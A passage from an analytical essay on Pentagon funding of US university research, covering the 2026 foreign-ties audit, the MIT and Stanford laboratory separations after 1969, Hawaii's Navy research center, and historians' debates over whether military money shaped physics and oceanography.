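These measures also raise questions under Directive 189, which protects the conduct of fundamental research as well as its reporting, because conducting research includes choosing collaborators. Congress has passed a ban covering the Section 1286 list, so the directive's exception for statutes applies there. The matrix lists that ban under actions prohibited by law, but for the wider set of 13 lists it cites the Department's own memos. A university could argue that the Department has gone further than the directive permits. The Department could reply that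 it is choosing which projects to fund, and that the directive doesn't oblige it to fund anybody. This reply is probably sufficient, but it would justify almost any condition on a grant.

#### The August order

On 17 August the Department of War (2026) told 30 universities to audit their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres that most American campuses had closed, and to report by 31 August. To remain eligible for federal research funding, the universities also had to assess whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research and end problematic partnerships.

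The Department did not name the universities. An official told the Associated Press anonymously that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* (2026) published the full list. Five of the 30 host a UARC: MIT, Johns Hopkins, Penn State, Texas at Austin and Southern California. Their centers received 72% of the Department's UARC money in fiscal 2024. The Department gave no reasons for its choice, but it cannot simply have chosen its largest contractors, because the list left out Carnegie Mellon and included Drake, Bryant and Northeastern State in Oklahoma.

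According to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties*, universities that refused could lose enough money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory to close whole research groups or departments. It is less clear whether the Department would have cut off sole-source work at Johns Hopkins, which the Navy needs.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Spreitzer told the Associated Press that the council had helped the government draw up the original list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. Spreitzer also feared that the Department would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

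The universities had little time to contest the order. In *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised them to find out what legal authority the order rested on and whether existing grant or contract terms already required the audit. They also advised universities not to end foreign relationships automatically, but to classify each by risk and record their reasons for keeping the safer ones.

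On 19 October the Department announced that all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions and that the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), which restates the Department's release. The Department praised seven universities for acting quickly and going beyond the minimum. Three of them, Penn State, Texas at Austin and Southern California, host centers.

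The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) reports the figure as 80 agreements, but the Department's wording is vaguer. The release gives no breakdown, so an action might have ended a joint laboratory or a dormant student exchange. Eighty actions across 30 universities is an average of fewer than three each, which fits both Spreitzer's claim that most universities had already moved away from such partnerships and the Department's view that some had not.

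Universities took some of these actions as a precaution, ending ties with organisations that the Department had not listed. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake is likely to drop a doubtful partner before being asked. The Department praised universities for doing so, and other universities probably noticed.

### How often results are held back

No published study appears to measure how much defence-funded university research goes unpublished because of restrictions, or how long approval delays the rest, either at the centers or under ordinary grants. The evidence consists of rules, official memos and complaints, which are a poor guide to frequency. Two memos within two years suggest that officials were restricting fundamental research often enough to annoy universities, but they do not show how many projects were affected.

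Counting published papers would not show how much contract restrictions limit publication, because the count leaves out papers that engineers never wrote. A professor may also turn down a restricted contract and study something else with other funding, and the publication record would still look normal.

Better data probably exist inside the government. Contracting officers receive written requests under the DFARS clause, so someone could count the requests, the refusals and the days each answer took. The Defense Technical Information Center collects the Department's scientific and technical reports. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) confirms this duty for research contracts. Technical documents carry a distribution statement that sets who may receive them, from the general public to narrow official audiences. If the center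 published yearly counts of each university's reports under each statement, outsiders could compare MIT's institute with the Johns Hopkins laboratory and check whether restrictions became less common after the 2013 rule.

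## Who decides on campus

Academic independence depends on whether researchers can choose their topics, whether the university can refuse work, and whether it is free from financial pressure that would make refusal unrealistic. A professor can be free to publish every result but have had little say in what to study, and a university can accept terms it dislikes because it needs the money. The best evidence is on refusals because universities argued about them in public, whereas nobody keeps a list of the topics professors gave up or the contracts trustees were afraid to question.

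### Choosing a topic

No defence agency can order a professor to study something. But Widder and colleagues point out that in its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, one of its least restrictive awards, the Department of Defense invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to "long-term national security needs". They argue that professors learn to frame problems as the Department would because this improves their chances of funding. Professors might equally well do the research they already had in mind and add a paragraph to the proposal about its military use.

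Around 1970 a group of Stanford graduate students collected descriptions of about 100 of the university's defence contracts and asked the professors and military officials involved what the work was for. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that the professors described broad scientific questions, while the officials described a narrower set of uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that whether research counted as basic, "like beauty", depended on who was looking at it. The professors may have chosen their research freely, with the Army finding its own uses for the results, or they may have stopped noticing the Army's purpose. The students could not tell which, because they had no way to learn what the professors would have studied with other funding.

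A faculty vote against classified research can make a university more independent, but it also restricts professors who want to do military work. When Stanford's faculty began asking about secret contracts in 1966, the engineer Frederick Terman, a former provost, replied that academic freedom included the right to take them. Virtually all the faculty in the electronics laboratories held security clearances, and so did a third of the students.

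Engineers employed by a UARC have less choice than professors because they work on whatever a military office has ordered. Their position is similar to that of engineers at a company, who can also leave their jobs.

### MIT and Stanford after 1969

In 1969 MIT ran two large defence laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly on air defence and related electronics. The Instrumentation Laboratory, led by its founder, Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. It had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts.

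Students and faculty at MIT stopped research on 4 March 1969 to protest against military work. They objected above all to the Navy's Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) is the fullest account, but it is Draper Laboratory's own anniversary history and favours the laboratory's side. In April MIT's president, Howard Johnson, rejected a demand to suspend all weapons research and instead appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, dean of the management school.

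The Pounds panel, which reported that autumn, assumed that MIT would keep both laboratories and recommended less secrecy and a better balance between military and civilian projects. MIT's executive committee went further, deciding that MIT should take on no new work designing systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", although it could still advance technology with defence uses. Draper, who objected to the new policy, soon left as director. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) described this in October as a retirement. But according to Morgan and colleagues, who date the departure to 1970, Draper told the New York Times "I was fired".

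Johnson made the 1969–70 academic year a trial of the new rule. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan reviewed every proposal from the two laboratories and delayed one to design the guidance system for the Navy's next missile, Trident I. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's work complied with the rule but that the work of the other laboratory, which MIT had renamed the Draper Laboratory, did not. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* quotes a description of Lincoln's research as "not so close to the hardware". MIT first made Draper a separate division with its own board, and on 1 July 1973 it became an independent nonprofit.

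Stanford's protesters targeted classified work in the university's electronics laboratories. They also targeted the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that Stanford had created in 1946 to do contract research. By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with 1,000 faculty at the university. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts and the university held $16.4 million. SRI's projects included studies of chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia.

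On 9 April 1969 protesters occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory and stayed for nine days. On 24 April the academic senate passed rules that effectively ended classified research on campus. Most members of a joint committee of faculty and students wanted Stanford to sell the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to itself, with a contractual ban on the most objectionable kinds of work. A minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and redirect its research. On 13 May the trustees decided to separate SRI without restrictions, arguing that imposed reform would cripple a first-rate institution. SRI agreed to pay Stanford 1% of its revenue until the total reached $25 million, which would have taken about 43 years at its 1969 revenue of $58 million.

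### What separation changed

The work moved, much of it only a short distance. When one of Stanford's electronics laboratories closed that autumn, 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI, whose headquarters were a couple of miles from campus. Six others started businesses.

Draper Laboratory stayed in Cambridge. The Navy gave it responsibility for the Trident I guidance system in 1971, when it was still formally a division of MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. Draper later worked on the Air Force's MX missile and on Trident II. It now reports more than 2,300 employees and about $850 million in revenue on its *About Us* page. That is slightly more staff than at the height of the Apollo program, when half of them worked for NASA. Nothing here suggests that separating from MIT reduced Draper's weapons work.

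Separation gave control to the laboratories' own managers and boards. Morgan and colleagues list easier decisions "without the involvement of the Institute hierarchy" among its benefits, along with the right to charge fees and build up reserves. Sheehan's committee had been able to delay a missile proposal, but no one at MIT could do that after separation. Stanford's trustees gave up even more power, since they had elected SRI's directors every year and could dissolve it at any time, according to Bauer and Cleaver, who wrote a minority report on the institute.

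Many of the student activists at MIT had opposed separation for this reason. They wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them to peaceful work. This probably would not have succeeded. Draper's engineers could have moved to companies, as Stanford's moved to SRI, and the Navy would have found someone else to design its missile guidance systems.

Personal ties between MIT and Draper Laboratory also continued after the two separated. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the laboratory's directors were affiliated with MIT, according to its 1979 annual report, and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in a year. MIT's catalogue for students mentioned "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the annual report listed Trident and cruise missiles.

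The campuses changed more than the weapons programs did. Stanford stopped doing classified research but kept taking defence money, and in fiscal 2024 it spent $99.4 million from the Defense Department on research. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, that is about 30% less than its military contracts in 1969, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

### Hawaii's conditions

The Navy selected the University of Hawaii to host a UARC in July 2004, and the university's governing board, the regents, provisionally approved it that November. On 28 April 2005 about 30 students and faculty occupied the office of the interim president, David McClain, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Protesters occupy UH president's office* (2005). They vowed to stay until McClain cancelled the center.

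They left after seven days with a smaller concession, a commitment that the regents would discuss the proposal openly. In the University of Hawaii's *President's Statement* (2005), McClain promised not to take the proposal to the regents before October and to let both sides testify. Opponents also had some support in the Hawaii State Senate, whose *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 172* (2005) urged the university to hold hearings.

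In the consultation on the Navy's center, the faculty senate of the main campus at Manoa, its undergraduate association and its Native Hawaiian advisory council all recommended against it. The campus's interim chancellor, Denise Konan, did the same in November 2005. However, according to McClain (2006), in *Recommendation concerning the University Affiliated Research Center*, the overwhelming majority of Manoa's 100 most productive researchers were in favour, although Konan expected only about a dozen researchers to take part. Other estimates were at most two or three times higher.

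Konan also objected that the center would be embedded in the campus, whereas the Navy's other centers had their own buildings and staff. The argument that separate laboratories protect a university would not have applied to it. In response, McClain proposed attaching the center to the statewide university system instead of the Manoa campus. McClain also proposed that the center accept no classified orders for three years and keep the option to end any order that became classified, and that the university review the costs and benefits in the third year.

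One attraction was money. A faculty accountant estimated that the university would earn about 25% more from such a contract than from an ordinary one, because the Navy would reimburse more costs and pay a fee.

The regents approved the center on 27 September 2007 by seven votes to one, with one abstention, after five hours of mostly hostile testimony. Thompson (2007), in *UH regents vote 7-1 to permit Navy effort*, reported that they allowed up to $10 million a year in unclassified work, about 1% of the university's budget. After three years they would consider a two-year extension and whether to admit classified research. Jim Haynes, who cast the only vote against, had seen the damage on Kahoolawe, an island the Navy had used for target practice and never fully cleaned up.

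The opponents had delayed the center by more than three years and won real conditions, but they did not last. Yerton (2024) reported in *The University of Hawaii is about to get hundreds of millions* that the regents voted unanimously in September 2024 to let administrators complete a renewal worth up to $285 million over ten years. That allows $28.5 million a year, nearly three times the original cap without adjusting for inflation, and some of the work is now classified.

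The student senate had asked the university to cut its ties with the military, and six student senators testified against the contract. Many opponents were Native Hawaiian. In 2021, fuel spills from a Navy facility had contaminated the drinking water around Pearl Harbor and revived old grievances. Joshua Faumuina, the student representative on the board, shared the opponents' concerns but voted for renewal. He said, "I would rather have that money with us than with a weapons ..."

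Hawaii's defence income has hardly changed in dollar terms, which means it has fallen by about a third after inflation. In 2007 McClain said that the university had accepted $65 million in Department of Defense contracts the year before. In 2024 its research office reported about $65 million for the latest year, including $15 million to $20 million for the center. The center may have replaced defence money that the university was losing elsewhere, or some professors may have moved existing projects into it.

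### Other disputes since 2024

Hawaii's opponents were unusual in having a contract to vote on. At Carnegie Mellon, activists have targeted the university's corporate partners as well as its Pentagon research. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, reported that a local group called Against Carceral Tech wanted the university to ban defence contractors from recruiting and speaking on campus, and urged students not to work for such companies. A ban on recruiters would not affect the university's research contracts with the Department.

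Critics of military research more often complain that there is no dispute. The Nation surveyed new partnerships between the armed forces and universities, particularly in AI, and found no sign of serious debate among faculty, staff and students at any of them. One was the Air Force's $15 million AI Accelerator, which put Air Force personnel to work with professors and students at MIT. MIT had kept Lincoln Laboratory in 1970 partly because its research was further from finished weapons. Lincoln was also further from the students, in Lexington, while the accelerator is on the main campus.

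In 2024 Inside Higher Ed asked MIT and the University of Texas at Austin about their military partnerships. Texas did not reply, and MIT declined an interview with the accelerator's director. The historian Margaret O'Mara told the publication that the draft had made the Vietnam War personal for students, while today's weapons threaten them less directly. That probably explains much of the difference in student opposition. It also fits Hawaii, where students had grievances about land and water close to home.

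### How much universities depend on the money

The best figures on dependence come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. They cover university spending in fiscal 2024, including money that passed through the universities' UARCs but excluding FFRDCs such as Lincoln Laboratory.

| University | Federal research spending ($ million) | From Defense ($ million) | Defense share |
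|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 1,213.4 | 921.6 | 76% |
| Stevens | 59.6 | 43.1 | 72% |
| Utah State | 364.9 | 205.5 | 56% |
| Johns Hopkins | 3,618.1 | 1,835.1 | 51% |
| Penn State | 858.7 | 397.0 | 46% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 280.2 | 107.2 | 38% |
| Texas at Austin | 690.8 | 248.6 | 36% |
| Hawaii (Manoa and system office) | 252.0 | 77.0 | 31% |
| MIT | 595.1 | 135.1 | 23% |
| Stanford | 1,012.8 | 99.4 | 10% |
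| Harvard | 672.9 | 53.1 | 8% |
| **All universities surveyed** | **64,639.9** | **10,173.9** | **16%** |

A university can depend on the Department of Defense without having a UARC, and having one does not always create dependence. The University of Dayton, which has no UARC, received 95% of its federal research money from the Department, while the share at MIT, which has one, was 23%.

Johns Hopkins is the extreme case in dollar terms. Its Applied Physics Laboratory spent $2.55 billion on research in fiscal 2024 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics [NCSES], *Thirty institutions reporting the largest R&D expenditures*). That was 62% of the university's $4.13 billion total (NCSES, *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*), up from 57% in fiscal 2017 (calculated from Technical.ly, *Johns Hopkins leads all US universities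 in R&D spending*, 2018). Gowder of SSTI calculated that without the laboratory, the university would fall from first to 13th in the national ranking.

These figures also suggest that the federal survey of agencies understates how much the centers receive. The survey shows all fifteen UARCs together receiving $1.58 billion from Defense in fiscal 2024, but Johns Hopkins alone reported spending $1.84 billion of Defense money that year, most of it presumably at the laboratory. Some difference is expected because agencies record what they commit while universities record what they spend, but timing can hardly explain such a large gap. The universities' figures are probably more accurate, because their accountants have to charge each dollar to a contract.

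Estimates of Carnegie Mellon's dependence on the Department vary with what they count. Widder and colleagues, using the university's own figures, report that the Department supplied 42% of its research money in 2023. The 38% in the table covers only federal money and leaves out the university's Software Engineering Institute. In its financial results for fiscal 2025, the university reported that sponsored research had grown by $33.5 million, or 6.5%, partly because of the institute. This implies about $550 million of sponsored research, in an operating budget of $1.8 billion. If the 42% still held, the Department would be paying for about an eighth of that budget.

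An eighth of a budget is a lot to lose quickly, but most of that money pays researchers, so losing it would end jobs in engineering and computer science long before it closed the drama school.

### When federal money shrank

In August 2025 Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, described "signs of a marked decline" in new federal research awards. According to Higher Ed Dive, the university paused merit raises, limited hiring, cut nonessential spending and reduced staff, including 75 layoffs. These cuts came soon after a year of growth in research income, so administrators were reacting to money they expected to lose. A university in that position has a strong reason not to offend any large sponsor, even if nobody in Washington threatens it.

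It is harder to establish whether such caution affects what universities say about weapons. Inside Higher Ed recalled that in 2019, when Carnegie Mellon expanded its work with an Army AI task force, journalists asked Jahanian whether he would endorse a ban on autonomous weapons, and he declined. He may have been protecting the partnership, or he may have agreed with the government's position.

The Department of Defense is not the main source of pressure on most universities. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid for 55% of federally funded university research in fiscal 2024. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported that HHS supplied the vast majority of federal funding at the University of Pennsylvania, where that funding fell in 2025. The Department of Defense supplied 6% of Penn's federal research money.

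When the Department threatened 30 universities' federal research funding over their foreign partnerships in August 2026, all of them complied. This suggests that the Department's influence doesn't depend only on how much of a university's money it provides. Harvard complied although it gets only 8% of its federal research money from Defense. It gets 77% from Health and Human Services, and a university would not want to find out whether the threat extended to that money. Some of the 30 may also have agreed that the partnerships were unwise, so their compliance doesn't prove that they gave in to the threat.

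### The authority of university boards

Defenders of the centers can reply that nobody forces a university to have one, and that researchers apply for defence money because they want it. The Department of Defense wrote that its 2010 management plan "does not usurp the authority of university boards", and the plan recognises limits that a center's parent university imposes.

The Hawaii case partly supports this reply. The regents made the Navy wait, capped the money and excluded classified work, and the Navy accepted all of these conditions. The university's lawyers also examined a clause that would have let the Navy impose a task order without the university's agreement. They found that the Navy's other UARCs had received more than 3,000 orders since 1997, worth some $3 billion, and that the Navy had never used the clause against them. McClain concluded that the risk was small. He was probably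 right, but the Navy's never having used the clause is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a center that depends on orders for its funding seldom has reason to refuse one.

The plan protects the board from the Department but gives the faculty no protection against the board's decisions. Hawaii's regents used their authority to approve a center that the faculty senate, the student government and the chancellor of the main campus had all opposed. McClain defended the decision on the ground that a majority should not stop a minority of scholars from doing unpopular research. But leaving the decision to boards does little to answer professors who complain that nobody listened to them.

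Boards also vote too rarely to control the work. Hawaii's regents vote on a contract that may last ten years, and the center accepts individual orders between votes. MIT's 1969 committee, by contrast, reviewed proposals one at a time, and its objections to Draper's missile work contributed to MIT's decision to give up the laboratory.

The argument that researchers choose to apply for defence funding is strongest for tenured professors in fields with several sponsors, and weaker for a doctoral student whose adviser has no other funding.

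A board's practical freedom to refuse depends mostly on how much research money the university would lose. Hawaii's center brings in about 3% of the university's outside research money, so the regents could close it and the university would recover. The trustees of Johns Hopkins have the same legal authority, but doing what MIT did in 1970 would mean giving up 62% of the university's research spending.

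## Whether military money changed the direction of science

Physics and oceanography provide the best historical evidence on whether the sciences that the military favoured grew at the expense of others. Economists have since measured how defence spending affects patents and company research. Their comparisons isolate the effect of the spending better but are less relevant to universities.

### Who paid for physics

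Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind quantum electronics* examines how American physics came to be funded for national security reasons. Quantum electronics is the branch of physics behind the maser and the laser, which use energy stored in atoms to amplify microwaves or light. Forman counted the physicists, their papers and, above all, their budgets. According to Kaiser, spending on basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War.

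Forman found that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission together provided 96% of academic physics funding in 1949, and their share had risen to 98% by 1954. Kaiser's slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), attribute both shares to the military, but the commission was nominally a civilian agency, although it ran the nuclear weapons complex. It also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, so the Department of Defense's own share was probably well short of 96%. Combining the two agencies still suits Forman's question, since both had a weapons mission.

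If 2% to 4% of a budget that had grown 25-fold came from other sources, those sources were giving physics roughly half to all of what the whole field had received before the war. Before the war, foundations and industry paid for most academic research, and the federal government paid for very little outside agriculture, according to *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020). The old patrons therefore did not keep up with the field's growth, and some may have withdrawn. A physicist who wanted to avoid military money in 1954 had to compete with far more colleagues for a sum no larger than the prewar total.

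Forman argued that the money changed the kind of work physicists did as well as the amount. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons valued it only for its usefulness. His main example was quantum electronics. The Office of Naval Research believed that the new techniques were revolutionising microwave technology and asked Charles Townes, an inventor of the maser, to organise a conference on them for September 1959. By the early 1960s almost every agency in the three services was funding laser research or talking of doing so, according to an assessment from the time in Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser*.

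It is unclear whether the military or the scientists set the direction of research. The agencies were partly pursuing the maser, which the physicist Charles Townes had invented, but the armed services had also supported the Columbia University laboratory where he made it. A history of grants alone cannot show whether the Navy created a field or recognised one early.

Leslie studied the same period at MIT and Stanford, where the laboratories in question took in tens of millions of dollars and thousands of scientists and graduate students, according to *Science policy and the Cold War*. Leslie devotes chapters to electronics, missile guidance, aeronautics, nuclear research, accelerators, solid-state physics and materials. The armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission wanted work in all of these fields, so they are useful for studying how military influence worked. But the list would leave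 out any subject that the two universities neglected, which makes it a poor guide to what research was lost. Leslie also reports that nobody at MIT denied how much the university had gained. The evidence from the two campuses therefore shows that research grew and that engineers took their problems from the military, but not that anyone left another topic.

Kevles starts from similar facts but reaches a different conclusion. By the late 1940s the government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Korean War raised spending permanently. In Kevles's account, the physics that flourished on this money also became part of the national security system "across a broad front", and Forman would probably have agreed with that.

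Readers usually take Kevles to be making a deeper objection too, that the military could not have distorted physics because there was never an undistorted physics. On this reading, physicists have always needed patrons, and physics is whatever physicists do with the money they get. This is a good objection to Forman's vocabulary, since the Rockefeller Foundation also had preferences and nobody calls the physics of the 1930s distorted because of them. But it doesn't settle whether military money steered physics, because a historian can compare physics under two patrons without assuming that either was neutral.

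Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, re-examined quantum electronics and the neighbouring field of quantum optics, which supporters of the distortion argument use as their model cases. The physicists' papers show that people building military devices were also working on foundational questions about what quantum mechanics means, such as whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. Bromberg's detailed example is Marlan Scully, who helped develop the theory of the laser and did extensive work on foundations. His applied and basic research informed each other.

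This is a problem for Forman's argument. If device work had driven out fundamental work, device physicists should have been the first to give up fundamental work. However, one career doesn't show how common such careers were, and an established physicist could pursue interests that a doctoral student could not.

### From budgets to ideas

Kaiser criticises Forman on different grounds, calling his analysis "dollar determinism". In Kaiser's view, Forman established where the money came from but did not explain how it influenced scientists' ideas. Kaiser argues that it did so through the training of students.

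After the war, officials treated physicists as a strategic reserve. In 1950 the physicist Henry Smyth, then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, described scientific manpower as a "major war asset" that the country had to stockpile and ration. The commission built accelerators partly with this in mind. In 1948 its scientific advisers said that science required only one accelerator of a new, more powerful class, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. In a 1951 memo, the number of further accelerators to build was calculated by dividing the number of interested nuclear physicists by five, the size of an effective team. This gave two a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. In 1953, 75% of the physicists who finished doctorates with the commission's support took jobs with it.

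An agency that wants scientists more than their results can let them study whatever attracts them, and particle physics attracted a great many. The physicists could be right that nobody told them what to work on, and the commission could still have got what it was paying for. Neither Forman's account nor the physicists' own allows much for this possibility.

All academic fields grew after the war, but the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all fields combined. The share of Americans aged 25 to 29 was falling, so a larger young population does not explain the growth. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Congress responded with $1 billion for education in subjects it considered useful for defence, including about 7,000 graduate fellowships in the first four years.

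The growth changed how professors taught. In the 1930s, examiners at the California Institute of Technology asked doctoral students about the uncertainty principle and the role of the observer. By the 1950s, students there were advising each other to memorise stock problems. Kaiser compared graduate courses in quantum mechanics from the mid-1950s and found that the style of teaching depended heavily on the size of the class:

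| Type of course | Average enrolment | Share of material on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| Pragmatic | 39.3 | 2.6% |

Kaiser found evidence against several other explanations. Researchers outside the United States were still working on the puzzles, so physicists had not solved them. Some physicists held on to the older style, so war work had not turned everyone into a pragmatist. The style of a department's courses did not match the kind of jobs its students took, which counts against the idea that employers in the weapons business dictated the syllabus.

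The most useful evidence comes from other countries. In Canada and Britain, where enrolments rose similarly, the textbooks were much like the American ones. In Western Europe, where universities faced little enrolment pressure, textbooks kept long sections on philosophy that American reviewers called excessive.

The crowding affected research as well. In the mid-1950s a committee at Berkeley judged that a theorist working on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be particularly valuable to the department. Such work rarely gave students thesis topics, and Berkeley had many students who needed them. The pressure eased after the boom ended. The American Institute of Physics' job registry listed 514 jobs for 449 students in 1963, but only 53 jobs for 1,053 students in 1971. In 1972 Stanford physicists started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

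The growth of physics displaced work on the philosophy of quantum mechanics, although no official objected to it. This is the best evidence that Cold War priorities affected the content of an academic science. It is also compatible with Bromberg's account of Scully, because a well-established professor could work on foundations even though a department with a hundred doctoral students had reasons not to encourage it.

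The boom in physics enrollment is weaker evidence about military money itself, because a civilian program that trained as many physicists as quickly would presumably have filled the same lecture halls. The military matters here only to the extent that it caused the boom. It probably caused much of it, since Congress justified the fellowships by the Soviet threat, but veterans' education benefits and general prosperity also filled classrooms. Benefits for veterans, nearly all of them men, are one likely reason women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s.

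### The Navy and the ocean

Just after the Second World War, American oceanography depended heavily on the Office of Naval Research. Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* that the Navy's needs decided both what oceanographers learned about the sea and what they left unexamined. The submersible Alvin and the study of underwater sound illustrate the two parts of this argument fairly well.

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts has operated Alvin, a submersible that carries scientists to the sea floor, since 1964. According to Oreskes, as summarised by Watkins and Ohnesorge, its builders intended it for submarine warfare and rescue, and scientists used it for basic research only afterwards. In its early years its crews looked for sunken submarines and for a hydrogen bomb that the Air Force had lost off Spain. Popular histories of Alvin, including the one Woods Hole presents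 to visitors, contain little about the Navy's role.

In 1977 scientists diving in the submersible Alvin near the Galápagos Islands found hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the sea floor, with whole communities of animals living on chemical energy instead of sunlight. The Navy had not been looking for them. It expected deep-sea research to fit its "mission profile", which favoured problems such as underwater sound and salvage at sea. People who think military money enlarges science can therefore cite the vents as a good example. Without the Navy there would probably have been no Alvin in the 1960s, and biologists might have waited a long time to learn that such animals existed.

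Oreskes does not deny that the discovery was important, but she argues that the Navy's priorities still affect the field's methods and that deep-sea scientists had to work within them. For example, the Navy did not support an early proposal to use the submersible Alvin to search for giant squid. A civilian agency might not have paid for the search either, or for Alvin itself.

The Navy's main interest was underwater sound, because sonar depends on it. Sound bends at the thermocline, a layer of the ocean where temperature changes quickly with depth, so a submarine underneath can be hard to detect. The Navy therefore paid oceanographers to study the layer. One result was the Stommel–Arons model, named after Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons, which describes how deep water circulates through the world's oceans. The Navy's influence improved basic science in this case because, according to Oreskes,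 its concerns drew attention to a subject that almost everyone else had ignored.

Decades later, a group that included the oceanographer Walter Munk proposed to measure climate change with sound, in a project called Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate. Sound travels faster in warm water, so a sound that crosses an ocean basin slightly sooner each year is a sign of warming. The public objected that the noise might harm whales and other marine mammals, and the scientists had to investigate that risk first. They had little earlier work to rely on because the Navy had neglected marine biology. Oreskes notes that this neglect also discouraged research on the harm that the Navy's own equipment might do to animals.

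Secrecy is a separate complaint, and the best documented one. The Navy classified detailed measurements of the sea floor, so mapmakers had to blur their results before showing them to colleagues without clearances. Oreskes argues that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, because most geologists could not examine some of the best evidence.

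#### The case against Oreskes

A former manager at the Office of Naval Research, who had also been a researcher at Woods Hole and had known many of the people in the book, wrote a long and hostile review of it. The first of the reviewer's three main objections was that the office told its managers to find the best scientists, fund them without fuss and let them choose their problems, and that most oceanographers of the period did not feel constrained. The reviewer remembered finding an official document about the military relevance of work at Woods Hole in the early 1970s. It described uses the scientists had never mentioned, and the reviewer thought officials had made them up so they could fund what the scientists wanted to do.

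This story is a problem for Oreskes's argument, because it means that a statement of military purpose in the files may be no evidence of why anyone did the research. It is also the recollection of one person whom the system treated well. Marine biologists whose field the Navy did not fund had no such memories, and the reviewer's colleagues were not in a position to notice what was lost by their absence.

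The reviewer also objects that a project can be both basic and useful, and that every funder has to turn some work down. Both points are true. The Navy chose broad areas, such as physical oceanography and geophysics, and let scientists choose their own problems within them, but limiting the choice to a short list of fields still steers research. The reviewer and Oreskes agree about most of what the Navy did. They disagree about whether a scientist who picks a problem from the Navy's preferred fields has been directed, which is partly a dispute about what "directed" means.

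They agree on one harm, that classification held back the study of the sea floor. The reviewer also points out that the Office of Naval Research paid for independent studies of sound and marine mammals and did not try to influence them. However, the reviewer funded those studies as a manager there, in a job that began in 1987, decades after the Navy started using sonar widely.

Oreskes argues persuasively that the Navy left marine biology with less attention than physical oceanography. Her case that the Navy displaced biological research is weaker, because biologists generally did not lose money they already had. The Navy enlarged oceanography, but very unevenly.

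#### What a civilian agency did

The history of the National Science Foundation offers evidence for both sides on what might have happened without the Navy. In the 1950s the foundation had little money for oceanography and, by the reviewer's account, decided not to fund anything that the Office of Naval Research was already funding. Navy funding therefore held back civilian funding, as Oreskes's supporters would expect.

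In 1970 the alternative, civilian funding, was nearly tried. The Mansfield Amendment barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a direct connection to a military function. The reviewer estimates that this could have moved more than $300 million of the Navy's basic research to the National Science Foundation, but the foundation's budget did not grow to match, and the Navy kept funding most of the same people. This suggests that by then Congress would not have replaced lost defence money dollar for dollar. It is poor evidence about 1946, before the system existed, when Congress was still debating what a civilian foundation should do.

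Over time the two agencies divided the work. Oceanographers found it easier to develop a new instrument with Navy money and then get ship time from the foundation to use it. This probably suited everyone involved, but it meant that even research with purely civilian funding often depended on equipment the Navy had chosen to pay for.

### What economists have measured

Economists have tried to compare places or companies that received defence money with similar ones that did not, which the historians could not do. Most of their results concern the volume of research, but two studies also provide some evidence about its direction.

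#### Company research: volume

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government research funding leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research. They used data on 26 industries in countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) over 23 years, and on more than 12,000 French firms between 1980 and 2015.

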